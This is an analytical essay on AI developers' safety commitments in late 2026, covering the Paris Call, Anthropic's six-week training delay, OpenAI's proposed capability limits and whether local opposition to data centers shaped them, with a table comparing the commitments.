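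On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta.

The signers promised ways to shut models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. Mistral signed it four months after getting the lowest score of any company in the AI Safety Index, so a signature evidently does not distinguish careful developers from careless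 ones.

Anthropic's announcement on November 30 was more concrete. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new leading model to help improve later models' abilities.

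Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, the delay would give up half of Anthropic's lead. A promise to pause is meant to produce this kind of delay, yet Anthropic had weakened its promise nine months earlier. A company can therefore act carefully without a binding commitment, but the public can't count on it to do so again.

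In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had earlier questioned whether Amodei should set the pace, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help preserve its lead. That motive fits Amodei's call for industry-wide limits better than it fits the delay, which lets rivals catch up. Anthropic also announced the delay after its shares had started trading, too late to help sell them in the initial offering, although the delay might still impress a new Congress.

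OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The proposal followed other calls for common rules, including one in July from 1,134 employees of AI companies.

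OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. A limit on perplexity would be specific, but it could miss abilities gained in later training. Two models that predict text equally well may also differ greatly in their skill at hacking.

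| Commitment | Stated reason | Likely pressure | Specific? | Costly? | Can outsiders check it? | Penalty? | Lasting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Safety, security and trust | The White House | Mostly not | Varies | Only what companies publish | No | Until laws replace them |
| Frameworks under SB 53 | Legal duty | State law | Partly: the company chooses the limits | Somewhat | Partly | Yes: up to $1 million per violation | Partly: the duty lasts, but the company can revise the text |
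| Anthropic's outside evaluators, September 2026 | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack | Incidents and expected laws | Partly | Somewhat | Yes, if the evaluators can publish | No | Anthropic can end it |
| Paris Call, November 9 | Shared responsibility for safe AI | Governments and reputation | Mostly not | Doubtful | Mostly not | No | No end date, but not binding |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 30 | Better security and alignment | Company initiative and expected laws | Yes: at least six weeks | Yes | Partly: the evaluators could confirm it | No | No: it may end in January |
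| OpenAI's capability limits, November 30 | Keeping people in control | Incidents, staff and expected laws | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | None proposed | Not yet in force |

The column on pressure is partly guesswork, because companies rarely admit that they acted under pressure. The rest of the table is more certain. Only the frameworks under SB 53 carry a penalty, and the most demanding voluntary commitment is the shortest.

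### Did opposition to data centers contribute?

None of the stated reasons in the table is about data centers. There could still be a connection, but showing one would require other evidence. A company might not want to admit that protests had influenced how it trains its models, since admitting it would encourage more protests.

The timing alone does not show that local opposition led to stronger safety commitments. Both appeared in 2026, but so did more capable models, the attack on Hugging Face, new federal demands and Anthropic's stock market debut. Rapid progress in AI could also have caused both without either affecting the other. It leads companies to build more data centers, which gives more towns something to oppose, and it produces agents that can do more damage, which gives developers more reason to be careful.

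The order of events is also evidence against a simple connection. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after Heatmap's poll found the public almost evenly split on local data centers, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. Most of the local restrictions Miklian counted came in 2026, after both governors had signed these bills. In February 2026, when opposition was already growing, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

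A better test would compare developers that depend on local consent to different degrees. Google and Meta build many of their own data centers, while Anthropic gets much of its computing power from other companies. If local opposition were a major cause, Google and Meta should have strengthened their model-safety commitments more than Anthropic did as towns began to refuse. The evidence so far suggests the opposite, since Anthropic delayed its training and Google and Meta did not even sign the Paris Call. But these are only three companies, and they differ in many other ways. A town that rejects a data center can also hurt a developer that planned to rent computing power from its owner.

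Internal documents could settle more directly whether needing community consent affects developers' model-safety commitments. An email in which an executive approved outside testing because a county was about to vote would be strong evidence that it does. It would also be strong evidence if a developer offered a model-safety commitment at a permit hearing and kept it after winning the permit.

### An indirect route through elections and state law

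Local opposition could still affect models without any company responding to it directly. Suppose a candidate wins a rural seat in a state legislature by opposing a data center. The next year, the legislature considers a bill to require outside testing of AI models. The new member, who distrusts the developers after the fight at home, votes for the bill, and it passes by one vote. Developers would then have to submit their models for outside testing, even though the residents who started the campaign may have wanted only to protect their wells.

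The first part of this route clearly exists. Voters sided against data centers on all 42 ballot questions in November, and some newly elected members of Congress want a national moratorium. States have also led AI regulation in America. The three federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

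The later steps are less certain. As with a national moratorium, legislators could satisfy most opponents with rules on water and power alone, and developers may offer to accept them to avoid limits on their models. If Congress overrode state AI laws after all, a state legislator's vote for model testing would achieve nothing.

Researchers could test whether local opposition to data centers makes legislators more likely to support AI safety bills. They would compare members whose districts had a fight over a data center with similar members whose districts did not, looking at votes on these bills before and after the fights began. If support grew more among the first group, local opposition would be a plausible cause. A national change in opinion about AI would be a better explanation if support changed by about the same amount in both groups.
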